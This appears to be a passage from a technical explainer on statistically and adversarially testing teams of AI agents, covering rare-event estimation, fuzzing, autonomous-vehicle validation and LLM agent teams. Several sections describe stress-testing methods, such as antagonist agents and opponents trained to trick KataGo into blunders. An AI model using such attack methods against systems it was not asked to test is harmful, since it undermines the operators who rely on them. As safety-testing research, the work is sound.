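A hardness result applies to a class of inputs as a whole, and many inputs in that class may be easy. Suppose the tiling puzzle has only black and white tiles, and neighbouring tiles must have different colours, so the solution is a chessboard pattern. An agent can work out the colour of its square from the last binary digits of the row and column numbers, so it needs to remember only one bit, even on a grid with about a million squares. The designer does not have to search through the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible tables for that grid.

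Fortnow likewise points out that even if P and NP are different, existing solvers may work well on the problems people care about. Searching compactly described models like the bridge-maintenance model is PSPACE-hard in general, but Gross's exhaustive search of that model was fast because the trained policy could reach relatively few states. No one could have known this in advance from the problem's complexity class.

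## How much can random simulation establish?

A tester can estimate how often a group of agents fails by running it from randomly chosen starting states and counting the failures, and may not need to enumerate the joint states. The margin of error depends on the number of runs and hardly at all on the number of joint states, just as a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has about the same margin of error in Iceland as in India.

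### Why the number of joint states does not matter

Suppose a tester runs N independent episodes, each of which fails with the same unknown probability p. The tester's estimate p̂ is the share of episodes that failed. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average over random runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it is wrong by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

For a margin of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This gives N ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 episodes.

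The formula contains neither the number of agents nor the number of joint states. For the five drones on a 20 × 20 grid, 18,400 starting positions cover almost none of the 10¹³ possible ones, but they still estimate the failure rate to within a percentage point. Two hundred drones would need the same number of episodes, though each episode would take longer to simulate because the computer would have to run 200 policies at every step.

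A tester can also check many failure conditions on the same episodes. Keeping the one-point margin for 1,000 conditions at once requires raising N to only about 53,000.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin of error than necessary when failures are uncommon. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran three single agents from 1,000 random configurations each and measured failure rates of 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent. For 1,000 episodes, the inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points, whereas an exact calculation puts the first agent's true rate between about 0.55 and 2 per cent.

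### What a clean run of tests shows

A margin of one percentage point is too wide if a failure is a mid-air collision, because the tester could not distinguish a team that collides on one flight in 200 from one that never collides. In such cases, the tester needs to know how small the failure rate is.

If each episode fails independently with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures in N episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. After a run with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. That value is about 3/N, because ln(20) is about 3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million episodes without a failure.

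Estimating the failure rate takes more episodes than bounding it. A tester has to see about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent of its value, according to a formula that Kalra and Paddock (2016) use in *Driving to Safety*. The table assumes 200 steps per episode and a computer that simulates 1,000 joint steps a second.

| Failure probability | Clean episodes to bound it | Time | Episodes to estimate it within 20% | Time |
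|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 minute | 9,600 | 32 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 minutes | 960,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 7 days | 96 million | 7 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 19 years | 96 billion | 600 years |

A well-funded tester can split the simulations across many computers and so test for failure rates as low as one in a million. But at that rate, an operator who runs a million episodes a day could still have a failure every day. The count of test episodes also starts again whenever somebody retrains the agents. As Marzari and colleagues note, sampling gives confidence guarantees rather than absolute safety.

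### Test miles and test hours

Physical tests are much slower. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Testers would need 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that cars with a 20 per cent lower death rate were safer. Reported crashes are much more common, at 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure, and the same fleet could drive that far in a month.

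Butler and Finelli made a similar argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight computer may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. One copy would run for 1.14 million years before the expected first failure, and 10,000 copies would run for 114 years. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected time to failure falls to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), however, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

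These calculations treat the system as a black box, with no prior knowledge of it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody develops a car that way, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

Prior knowledge reduces the testing needed only if it has already ruled out failures too rare to appear in the tests. Suppose a tester is 90 per cent sure that a group of agents fails once in a million episodes, and thinks the only other possibility is once in a thousand. After 5,000 episodes without a failure, the tester is 99.9 per cent sure of the lower rate. But if the other possibility is one failure in 100,000, the same 5,000 episodes raise the tester's confidence only from 90 to 90.4 per cent.

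### Why a tester cannot multiply separate failure rates

Testing each part alone and combining the results can save episodes, but the simplest way of combining them assumes that the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined this approach for systems in which three separately written programs vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each program fails once in 10⁵ hours and the failures are independent, two particular programs fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours.

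Suppose the programs actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours because the programmers tended to make the same mistakes. A hundred years of testing would have only about an 8 per cent chance of showing a joint failure, so the testers would probably conclude that the programs were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint errors than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

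Agents trained in one simulator, or copied from one network, are likely to share mistakes, which makes it unreliable to estimate the group's failure rate from their separate rates. Emergent failures such as the blocked crossroads make the estimate even less reliable, because they can occur when every separate rate is zero, so the tester has to sample the whole group.

### How importance sampling finds rare failures

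*Safe Start* (2026) describes the usual result of plain sampling for a very rare event, which is an estimate of exactly zero. A standard remedy is importance sampling. The tester draws episodes from a different distribution Q, in which failures are more common than under the true distribution P, and then corrects for this. An episode x gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ),

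where f is 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as Q gives every possible failing episode some chance of appearing.

Suppose the crossroads is quiet, and each arm has a car waiting 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All four arms are then occupied with probability 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸, and plain sampling would need 9.6 billion draws to estimate that probability to within 20 per cent.

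The tester instead puts a car on each arm with probability one half, so the junction blocks in one draw out of 16. Each blocked draw gets the weight (0.01/0.5)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate averages 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ / 16 = 10⁻⁸, the correct value. About 1,440 draws give the same precision as the 9.6 billion.

### What many agents do to the weights

At the crossroads, the tester changed only the starting state. If the tester also changes the agents' random choices during the episode, the weight becomes a product of one ratio for each changed decision, and such products soon vary enormously.

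The second moment of a ratio, which is the average of its square under Q, measures this variation. It is 1 for an unchanged decision. If a policy chooses left or right with equal probability and the tester changes this to 55 and 45 per cent, the second moment is 0.5²/0.55 + 0.5²/0.45, or about 1.01. One such change is harmless. But if all five agents in a team have a second moment of 1.01 at each of 200 steps, whatever has happened before, the weight of the episode has a second moment of

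1.01^(5 × 200) ≈ 21,000.

As a rough guide, 21,000 of these weighted episodes provide as much information about a typical average as one ordinary episode. With ten agents, the number rises to about 440 million. The variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps even in a simple task. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives an example in which one agent walks left or right round a small ring of states.

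The growth is not inevitable, because only the weights of failing episodes enter the estimate. At the crossroads, those weights were all small and equal. An ideal Q would produce only failing episodes, in their natural proportions, and a single episode would then give the exact answer. But the tester would already have to know how the group fails to build it. As a practical compromise, the tester can change only the few decisions that make a failure more likely. If the tester changes one agent's decisions at ten steps, the second moment is only 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10.

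Researchers have found other ways to control the variance. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) cites a method that weights the states an episode passes through instead of the whole sequence of decisions, though this is harder for a group with 10²⁸ joint states. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses the fact that a system usually has far fewer ways of failing than random inputs. If wind pushes five drones in two directions for 200 steps, there are 2,000 random numbers, and a table of how they vary together has two million entries. The method instead learns a much smaller description for each way of failing, and its tests included a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

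In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents whose own random outputs can cause a failure. They build Q by slightly changing the weights of the agent's neural network, which alters thousands of linked choices together. They tested this on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion, but each test involved a single agent.

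Importance sampling can also go wrong without any visible sign. If Q rarely produces one kind of failure, most test runs will miss it, so the estimate will be too low and its margin of error misleadingly small.

### Splitting

Multilevel splitting makes failures more common without changing any agent's choices, so there are no likelihood ratios to multiply. The tester picks a measure of how close the group is to failing, such as the smallest distance between two drones, and sets several levels. The tester then runs a batch of episodes and saves the joint state of each one that reaches the first level. New copies start from those states with fresh random numbers, and the process repeats for every level. To estimate the failure probability, the tester multiplies the fractions of episodes that got from each level to the next.

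Suppose a tenth of the runs pass each of six levels, so the failure probability is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the tester needs 6,000 short runs, and in the ideal case the estimate has a relative standard error of about 23 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million episodes to match that precision.

Splitting needs randomness after the starting state, because otherwise all the copies do the same thing. The simulator must save everything that affects the future, including the agents' memories. The measure of how close the group is to failure must also change before the failure happens. Two drones on a collision course get steadily closer, but a junction with three cars clears normally, with no sign of a partial block. If the group fails suddenly, reaching the last level is as rare as the failure itself.

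### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

The best evidence that these methods work with many interacting agents comes from traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested an automated car among simulated vehicles that normally drove as people do in recorded traffic. At each step, a formula estimated whether any of these vehicles could soon cause a crash. If so, the step counted as critical, and a neural network set the probability that the most dangerous vehicle would make its most dangerous move, while the others kept driving normally. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of steps in the simulated highway tests were critical, so the weights stayed manageable.

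The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
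| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, the real car reacted to virtual traffic. Driving it through 25 million tests was impossible, so the ordinary-traffic figures there must be calculated. But for the 400-metre highway, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary episodes as a check. The car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 accelerated episodes and 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary ones, and after weighting the two rates agreed. The comparison with ordinary traffic also showed that one version of their training method produced an environment that underestimated the crash rate.

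Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposed safety test for outside assessors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from about 3,500 simulated laps that the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that no one had listed in advance. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a certain relative position, the car replanned its route and got stuck. The developers then fixed the fault.

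Accelerated testing was less important here because crashes were so frequent. Plain simulation would have produced 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles, but it would have needed 10 million miles to produce as many for a car as safe as a human driver.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sampler still changes only one vehicle at each step. This limits the weights, but crashes that need several vehicles to act unusually at the same moment stay rare. Such crashes exist, as Feng and colleagues found when they trained eight vehicles together to cause crashes and three of them boxed the car in.

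Both projects test one automated car among modelled human drivers. If ten automated cars share the road, their failures may depend on decisions by all ten, and the weights grow as described above when a sampler changes all of those decisions.

Industry has begun to use related methods. According to *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two learned samplers found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain simulation found none. Such samplers need importance weights to estimate how often failures happen, but not to find them.

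### What the estimates take for granted

These calculations assume frozen policies. If the agents keep learning, as in hide-and-seek, even a bound from three million episodes without a failure holds only for the checkpoint that was tested.

The starting states must also come from the right distribution. The same four cars with the same rule block the junction in one draw out of 16 if each arm is occupied half the time, but in one out of 100 million if each is occupied 1 per cent of the time. The distribution also covers which partners each agent meets. If each of five agents comes in ten versions, there are 100,000 joint policies, and testing each one for 18,400 episodes would take about 1.8 billion episodes. A tester who draws the versions at random needs only 18,400 episodes in total, but learns only the average failure rate, which can be low even if one combination always fails.

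Running more episodes does not correct the error from a simulator that differs from reality. If the simulated failure rate is 1 per cent and the real one is 3 per cent, a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 1 per cent. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) warns that rare-event methods often rely on simplified random models, which can make the simulation less realistic.

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real crash records from Michigan. This match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made mistakes to fit real crash statistics. It also does not show how people would react to an automated car. In the Autoware tests, the researchers gave the car the exact positions of other vehicles instead of camera and sensor data, so perception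 errors could not cause any crashes.

The two projects' results show how much can depend on such choices. The 2023 figure of 21 million ordinary tests on the urban track implies that Autoware crashed about once in 700,000 drives. In 2026, a newer version at the same facility crashed about once in 330 miles. The software, the traffic model and possibly the route differed, so the results do not contradict each other, but neither is a general crash rate for Autoware.

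The test oracle must make errors far less often than the agents do. If it raises a false alarm in one episode out of 1,000, a tester will almost never see three million episodes in a row without an alarm, however safe the group is. People cannot check the results by hand either, since watching three million one-minute episodes would take almost six years without a break.

Kang and colleagues point out that random configurations can be impossible for any agent, which inflates the measured failure rate. When comparing methods that generate test cases, they therefore counted a failure only if a separately trained, more reliable policy succeeded in the same configuration. This check can discard real failures that both policies share. At the crossroads, if the separately trained team had learned the same give-way rule, it would also wait for ever, and the tester would dismiss the blocked junction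 as impossible.

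## How do testers search for failures of the whole group?

In search-based testing, testers use the results of earlier episodes to choose the next one. They run an episode, score it, slightly change one of the best-scoring cases and run the group again. The score usually measures how close the episode came to a failure, how much it differed from earlier episodes, or both. If two drones narrowly miss each other, for example, testers can try a slightly different version of that episode, whereas in random simulation the near miss would not affect which episode they ran next. Software engineers call this method fuzzing when a program makes large numbers of such changes automatically.

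### How a score guides the search

The success of a search depends heavily on the score. Suppose a tester at the crossroads starts with one car, adds or removes a car on a random arm, and keeps the change only if the score rises. If the score is the oracle's verdict, the search never tries more than two cars, because every case without a block scores the same. The longest time any car waits is a better score. It is 0 steps with one car, 1 with two neighbouring cars and 2 with three, and with four the wait never ends.

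On a larger ring, searching with this score takes far fewer runs than random testing. Suppose a ring has 20 places for robots, each robot waits for its right-hand neighbour to leave, and the robots are blocked only when the ring is full. If each place is occupied half the time, random testing needs about a million runs on average to produce a full ring. A search that uses the score and starts with one robot needs about 200. Two of the 20 possible changes make the queue longer, so each improvement takes ten tries on average, except filling the last gap, which takes 20.

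Multilevel splitting could not use this signal because it relies on warning signs within an episode, whereas the search compares episodes with different starting states. But the search does not show how often the ring would block in normal use.

Jörg Denzinger's group at the University of Calgary developed this approach in the 2000s. Chan, Denzinger and colleagues, in *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games*, proposed measuring how near a game comes to an unwanted result. A genetic algorithm then searches for sequences of actions that produce the result, by repeatedly combining and altering the sequences that come nearest to it. Denzinger and Kidney (2006), in *Evaluating Different Genetic Operators in the Testing for Unwanted Emergent Behavior*, applied the idea to groups. They evolved teams of "attack agents" that share an environment with the tested agents, and scored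 each team by how near it brought those agents to the unwanted behaviour.

In *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, Kidney and Denzinger tested a team of agents that students had written for a class. Some of the evolved testers helped the team perform at its best, while others competed hard against it and revealed breakdowns in its cooperation.

### FairTest, step by step

A recent method searches for the kind of unfairness that "every car gets across" would miss. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, look for episodes in which a team's rewards are very uneven. Their oracle is Jain's fairness index,

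J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N (x₁² + … + x_N²)),

where xᵢ is agent i's total reward in the episode and N is the number of agents. J is 1 if all the agents earn the same and 1/N if one agent earns everything. In one task, three predators chase a prey, and each loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the prey. If two predators end with −10 and a third that lagged behind ends with −40, J is 3,600/5,400, or about 0.67. Wang and Xie count an episode of this task as a failure if J is 0.80 or less. A lone agent always has a J of 1, so every failure of this kind is emergent.

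The search uses three scores, and lower is better for each:

1. The first is J itself, measured after the group has run the episode.
2. The second is the predicted probability that the episode is fair. The prediction comes from a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its inputs are the agents' rewards and a coarse summary of the situations they went through.
3. The third measures how decided the agents were. For each agent and step, the program converts the policy's estimates of the actions' values into probabilities and adds up their squares. With five actions, the sum is 1 if the agent is certain and 0.2 if it is indifferent. A low average suggests that a small disturbance could change what the agents do.

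A full search has three rounds. Each round begins with 7,500 random runs of the trained policy. The program uses the second and third scores to select 1,500 of these, then alters them over three generations. To mutate an episode, the program returns to a random step, changes the agents' positions and velocities, and lets the group continue from there. It also joins the first part of one episode to the last part of another at a step where the two teams were in similar situations. The combined episode may be impossible, so the program runs it after the search to check. At the end of each generation, the program uses all three scores in choosing which episodes to keep.

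### How much better is FairTest than random testing?

Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents on three tasks: covering landmarks, foraging for food and chasing prey. They trained each team with two algorithms. In IQL, each agent learns independently, while QMIX trains the agents' value estimates together. The rival methods were random testing; GMT, which generates unusual starting states; STARLA, a genetic search designed for single agents; and MASTest, which was designed for teams. Each method had a stated budget of 18,000 episodes per run. The table shows the average number of failures over ten runs.

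| Task and training | Random | GMT | STARLA | MASTest | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, IQL | 84 | 546 | 39 | 1 | 1,127 |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 44 | 35 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 2,304 | 4,323 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 1,555 | 4,040 | 19,403 |
| Chase, IQL | 883 | 499 | 202 | 50 | 4,523 |
| Chase, QMIX | 433 | 273 | 238 | 47 | 1,931 |

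FairTest found between 1.4 and 5.1 times as many failures as the best competing method. STARLA and MASTest did worse than random testing in all six settings, and GMT did worse than random in the chase. MASTest was designed to find teams that fail at their task rather than teams that act unfairly.

The comparison may favour FairTest, though. Its two failure counts for foraging exceed the budget of 18,000 episodes, probably because the budget leaves out the random candidates. Three rounds, each with an initial run of 1,500 episodes and three more generations of 1,500, make exactly 18,000. The candidates would add 22,500, for a total of 40,500, or 2.25 times the rivals' budget. If the rivals' counts grew in proportion to their budgets, GMT would overtake FairTest on the landmark task, with about 1,230 and 1,660 failures. FairTest would still lead clearly on the other two.

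The second score is also less of a prediction than it seems, because the group has already run each candidate and the random forest receives the rewards that determine J. The program therefore largely selects episodes that have already turned out unfair. Wang and Xie tried FairTest without this selection step only in the chase, where that version found 1,046 and 469 failures, not many more than random testing. Most of FairTest's advantage in that task thus comes from the selection.

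Small changes to a failed episode often produce another failure, so a high failure count may include many versions of one problem. To check for this, Wang and Xie divided the joint states into cells and measured the share of cells that failing episodes passed through. In the chase with IQL, the selection step raised this share from 50 to 89 per cent, so it did more than repeat one failure. But in three of the six settings, GMT's failures covered more cells than FairTest's, even though GMT found far fewer failures.

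### Searching for positions that a weaker team handles better

A team can get a low score without playing badly, because some situations are hopeless. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing the tested team with weaker ones. Its method, MADRID, searched for mistakes by TiZero, a set of policies trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. Ten agents control the outfield players, and the game's own software controls the goalkeeper.

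Each test places the players and the ball on the pitch and lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match. A team gets 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. The search looks for starting positions θ with a high estimated regret,

V_θ(R, T) − V_θ(T, T),

where T is TiZero, R is a reference team, and V is the first team's average result against the second. If an older version of TiZero scores against the final version from a position where two copies of the final version produce no goal, the regret is 1.

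MADRID keeps the highest-regret positions it finds in an archive, with one slot for each combination of 160 areas of the pitch and 51 reference teams. The reference teams were 48 saved checkpoints of TiZero and three simple bots. At each step, the program picks a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly, and saves the result if its slot is empty or holds a position with lower regret. Because a new position can replace only the one in its own slot, the search cannot fill the archive with versions of a single mistake in one part of the pitch.

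From random positions, TiZero was stronger than all 51 reference teams. But Samvelyan and colleagues found positions all over the pitch where weaker teams did better. The reference team scored within the 128 steps in about 70 per cent of cases. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes scored own goals. Its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a slow-moving attacker could get past three of them.

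A version of the search that kept an archive but drew every new position at random did about as well at first and then fell behind, so altering archived positions helped. The method can miss mistakes that all the reference teams also make. It can also put players anywhere, so some positions may never arise in a match that starts from kick-off.

### Interfering with members of the team

MASTest, a search method that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation*, changes agents' actions during an episode. It does this in "critical states", situations where earlier runs tended to go wrong. It also rewards new behaviour by single agents and by the team. According to Wang and Xie, it represents the team's behaviour in each episode as a graph built from the agents' paths, and measures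 how far apart two graphs are.

The failures that MASTest found were on average 30 to 104 per cent further apart than those found by rival methods in a navigation task, and 74 to 370 per cent further apart in the video game StarCraft II. It also found more distinct patterns of failure in both. These results measure how varied the failures were, which may partly explain why MASTest did so poorly when Wang and Xie counted unfair episodes.

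When a tester changes an agent's action, the agent is no longer following its policy at that step. If the team then fails, this shows that it cannot recover from such an action, but not that the agent would ever choose that action itself.

ARTS, a 2020 method by Phan and colleagues, interferes more heavily. According to Kang and colleagues, it turns a chosen share of the agents into antagonists, which produces varied failures. In a team of ten, three antagonists can be chosen in 120 ways, so even this restricted test has many cases. A failure is less informative when the share is large, since almost any team of ten would fail with nine antagonists. A rescue team that fails when only one of its ten members works against it has a weakness worth fixing.

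Phan and colleagues used the same idea for training in a follow-up, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*. They trained competing teams of varying size and report better worst-case results than earlier methods in two cooperative tasks when some agents changed. Such training seems needed, since *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that policies tuned to cooperate well in ideal simulations often fail to withstand or recover from real-world disturbances.

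### Opponents trained to win

In a competitive game, a tester can keep the policy fixed and train an opponent to beat it, as Littman did with his soccer policies. The best-known modern target is KataGo, a leading Go program. Samvelyan and colleagues describe an attack in which trained opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo by tricking it into serious blunders. The opponents were poor at Go in general, and amateur human players could easily beat them.

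KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the trained opponent, and the trained opponent beats KataGo, forming a cycle like the one in rock, paper, scissors. Games against ever stronger conventional players might never have revealed KataGo's weakness.

A trained opponent may keep winning in the same way, which exposes only one weakness. *Diversity-oriented testing for competitive game agent via constraint-guided adversarial agent training* presents AdvTest, which adds constraints during training to make opponents win with different strategies. On four StarCraft II maps, AdvTest exposed a wider variety of failures than rival methods. In an earlier paper, *Behavior Learning-Based Testing of Starcraft Competition Entries*, Blackadar and Denzinger used learned sequences of actions to test the entries for some scenarios of a 2010 StarCraft competition. They found a weakness or a system crash in every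 entry.

### Testing teams of language models

Failures of language-model agents can be hard even to recognise, because the specification is scattered across prompts, settings and code. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 small open-source applications in which several of these agents work together. One of them, ShortsMaker, makes short videos with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. The director should produce the video and then end the session. But the settings do not allow any agent to speak twice in a row, so the director cannot then end the session, and the team gets stuck in a loop.

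FLARE first has a language model read the application's source code and write a specification of each agent's tasks and tools, the order in which the agents should act, and when they should stop. A language model also lists the behaviours the tests should cover. FLARE then runs the application repeatedly. Between runs, it may switch an agent to a different language model, change how random its output is, or, if the application has no fixed speaking order, rearrange the agents. It favours changes that reach new behaviours on the list. Finally, one language model compares the logs with the specification, and another checks its findings.

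FLARE found 56 failures of this kind and five ordinary crashes. In 25 cases, an agent did its task wrongly, for example by analysing property in Milan instead of Rome, as instructed. Another 16 involved tool use. In 11 cases the team stopped at the wrong time, and in the other four, agents spoke out of order. These last 15 are more clearly failures of the group. Some failures may also come from configurations that the owner would never deploy, since changing an agent's language model changes the joint policy.

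Three general-purpose fuzzers found only two to six crashes each, but they could not detect other kinds of failure. The best of them exercised the individual agents' behaviours almost as thoroughly as FLARE did, so much of FLARE's advantage probably comes from recognising failures rather than provoking more.

### What a coverage percentage means

Hui and colleagues report that FLARE covered 96.9 per cent of the behaviour between agents and 91.1 per cent of that within agents. Each figure is a percentage of the behaviours on a list that FLARE itself generated.

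For behaviour between agents, the list contains the orders in which they are allowed to act. ShortsMaker, the application that gets stuck in a loop, allows only one order, so a single matching run gives 100 per cent coverage, which FLARE achieved.

For behaviour within agents, the list contains each agent's tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: repeatedly producing no valid output, continuing after the work is done, and drifting off task. A perfectly reliable team could therefore never reach 100 per cent coverage. When the misbehaviour is excluded from the list, FLARE's coverage was 100 per cent for all 16 applications.

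The figures also depend on which language model draws up the list and matches the logs to it. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, coverage fell to 90.6 per cent between agents and 81.6 per cent within them, but the number of failures found, excluding crashes, rose from 56 to 67.

Coverage of joint states similarly depends on cell size. Suppose a tester records only which quarter of the 20 × 20 grid each of five drones is in. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, and 1,024 well-chosen starting positions would cover them all. But each cell contains 100⁵, or 10 billion, joint positions, and only one of them would be tested as a starting position.

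A search with high coverage may still find few failures. Kang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which state coverage was only weakly related to crashes. In their own comparison, SeqDivFuzz, a fuzzer that favours new sequences of states, found the fewest failures on two of three tasks. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps, because testers can next try the entries on the coverage list that no test has reached.

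### When does guided search beat random testing?

The number of failures a method finds in a fixed time is the number of tests it runs multiplied by the share that fail. Guiding the search can raise that share, but choosing each test takes time, so the method runs fewer tests. Kang and colleagues gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each on three single-agent tasks. The table shows random testing and the two fuzzers that found the most failures overall. Of the two, MDPFuzz favours cases whose results are sensitive to small changes, and QDFuzz keeps a varied archive, as MADRID does.

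| Method | Car climbing a hill | Walking robot | Simulated city driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 failures in 626,885 tests | 8,026 in 444,764 | 157 in 2,377 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 in 446,376 | 11,945 in 359,301 | 291 in 1,909 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 in 453,012 | 7,330 in 131,919 | 195 in 2,175 |

On the walking task, QDFuzz's tests failed about three times as often as random ones, but QDFuzz ran less than a third as many tests, so it found fewer failures overall. The other three fuzzers did far worse than random testing on the hill and walking tasks. One found only 97 failures of the walking robot in 12 hours.

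In the driving task, four of the five fuzzers had a share of failures similar to or higher than that of random testing, and three found more failures in total. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the task's complexity, since random tests are less likely to hit a failure in a large space. The slow simulator probably matters too. It limited every method to about 2,000 tests, so the time spent choosing them made little difference. The driving results are uncertain because MDPFuzz's failure count varied widely across its five runs.

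Both explanations suggest that guidance should help more with groups, which have more joint states and take longer to simulate. But Kang and colleagues didn't test teams, and they left out MASTest because it was designed for teams. Wang and Xie did test teams, but they compared methods by number of episodes instead of time, so their comparison leaves out the extra time guidance takes. Their results still show that a guided search can do worse than random testing when its score matches the failure poorly. Running random tests alongside any guided search is an easy way to check for this.

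### What does an unsuccessful search show?

If 18,000 random episodes pass, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one in 6,000. A guided search gives no such bound, because the program selects episodes instead of drawing them from the distribution that the group will face. Any random episodes at the start of the search do give a bound. For example, if none of FairTest's 22,500 random candidates failed, the rule would put the rate below one in 7,500.

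When a search finds no failures, the reason may be the search tool rather than the group's behaviour. On the landmark task with IQL, MASTest found an average of one unfair episode per run, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Since the counts are whole numbers, at least six of the ten runs must have found none. A tester who saw only one of those six runs would have concluded that the team was fair, although random testing found about 84 unfair episodes with the same budget.

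A tool that finds many failures can still miss most of the failures another tool finds. Kang and colleagues compared the starting cases from which different fuzzers reached failures and found almost no overlap.

The same problem affects tests of a repaired policy. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the failures that each fuzzer had found, then ran all the fuzzers again. After training on QDFuzz's failures, QDFuzz found 42 per cent fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 31 per cent more. Training on CureFuzz's failures left CureFuzz's count unchanged but raised the count from random testing by 48 per cent. A developer who repeated only the original search could have missed that the repair had made the robot worse in other situations. Training on SeqDivFuzz's failures reduced the counts from all six methods, even though SeqDivFuzz had originally found the fewest failures.

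Testers can make a clean result more informative by testing the search itself. They can plant faults in a copy of the group, for example by making one drone ignore messages from its left, and count how many the search finds. Wang and Xie list several tools that plant faults this way for single agents. If a search finds 19 of 20 planted faults and then nothing in the real group, faults like the planted ones are probably absent. But testers can only plant faults they have thought of, and researchers at OpenAI did not anticipate box surfing.

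## How can agents be tested with partners not known in advance?

Every method so far tests a group whose members the tester already has. But a self-driving car or a shopping agent also has to deal with other developers' agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that developers still test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. To prepare an agent for these interactions, a tester has to choose which policies to run it with, as well as which situations to start from.

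A line-up assigns one policy to each seat in the group. With 10 policies and 8 seats, there are 10⁸ line-ups. If the seats are interchangeable, only the number of copies of each policy matters, and the count falls to

17! / (8! × 9!) = 24,310.

Estimating the failure rate of one line-up to within a percentage point takes 18,400 random episodes, so testing every line-up of ten policies would take about 447 million. An eleventh policy adds 19,448 line-ups, and 50 policies give 1.7 billion line-ups in total.

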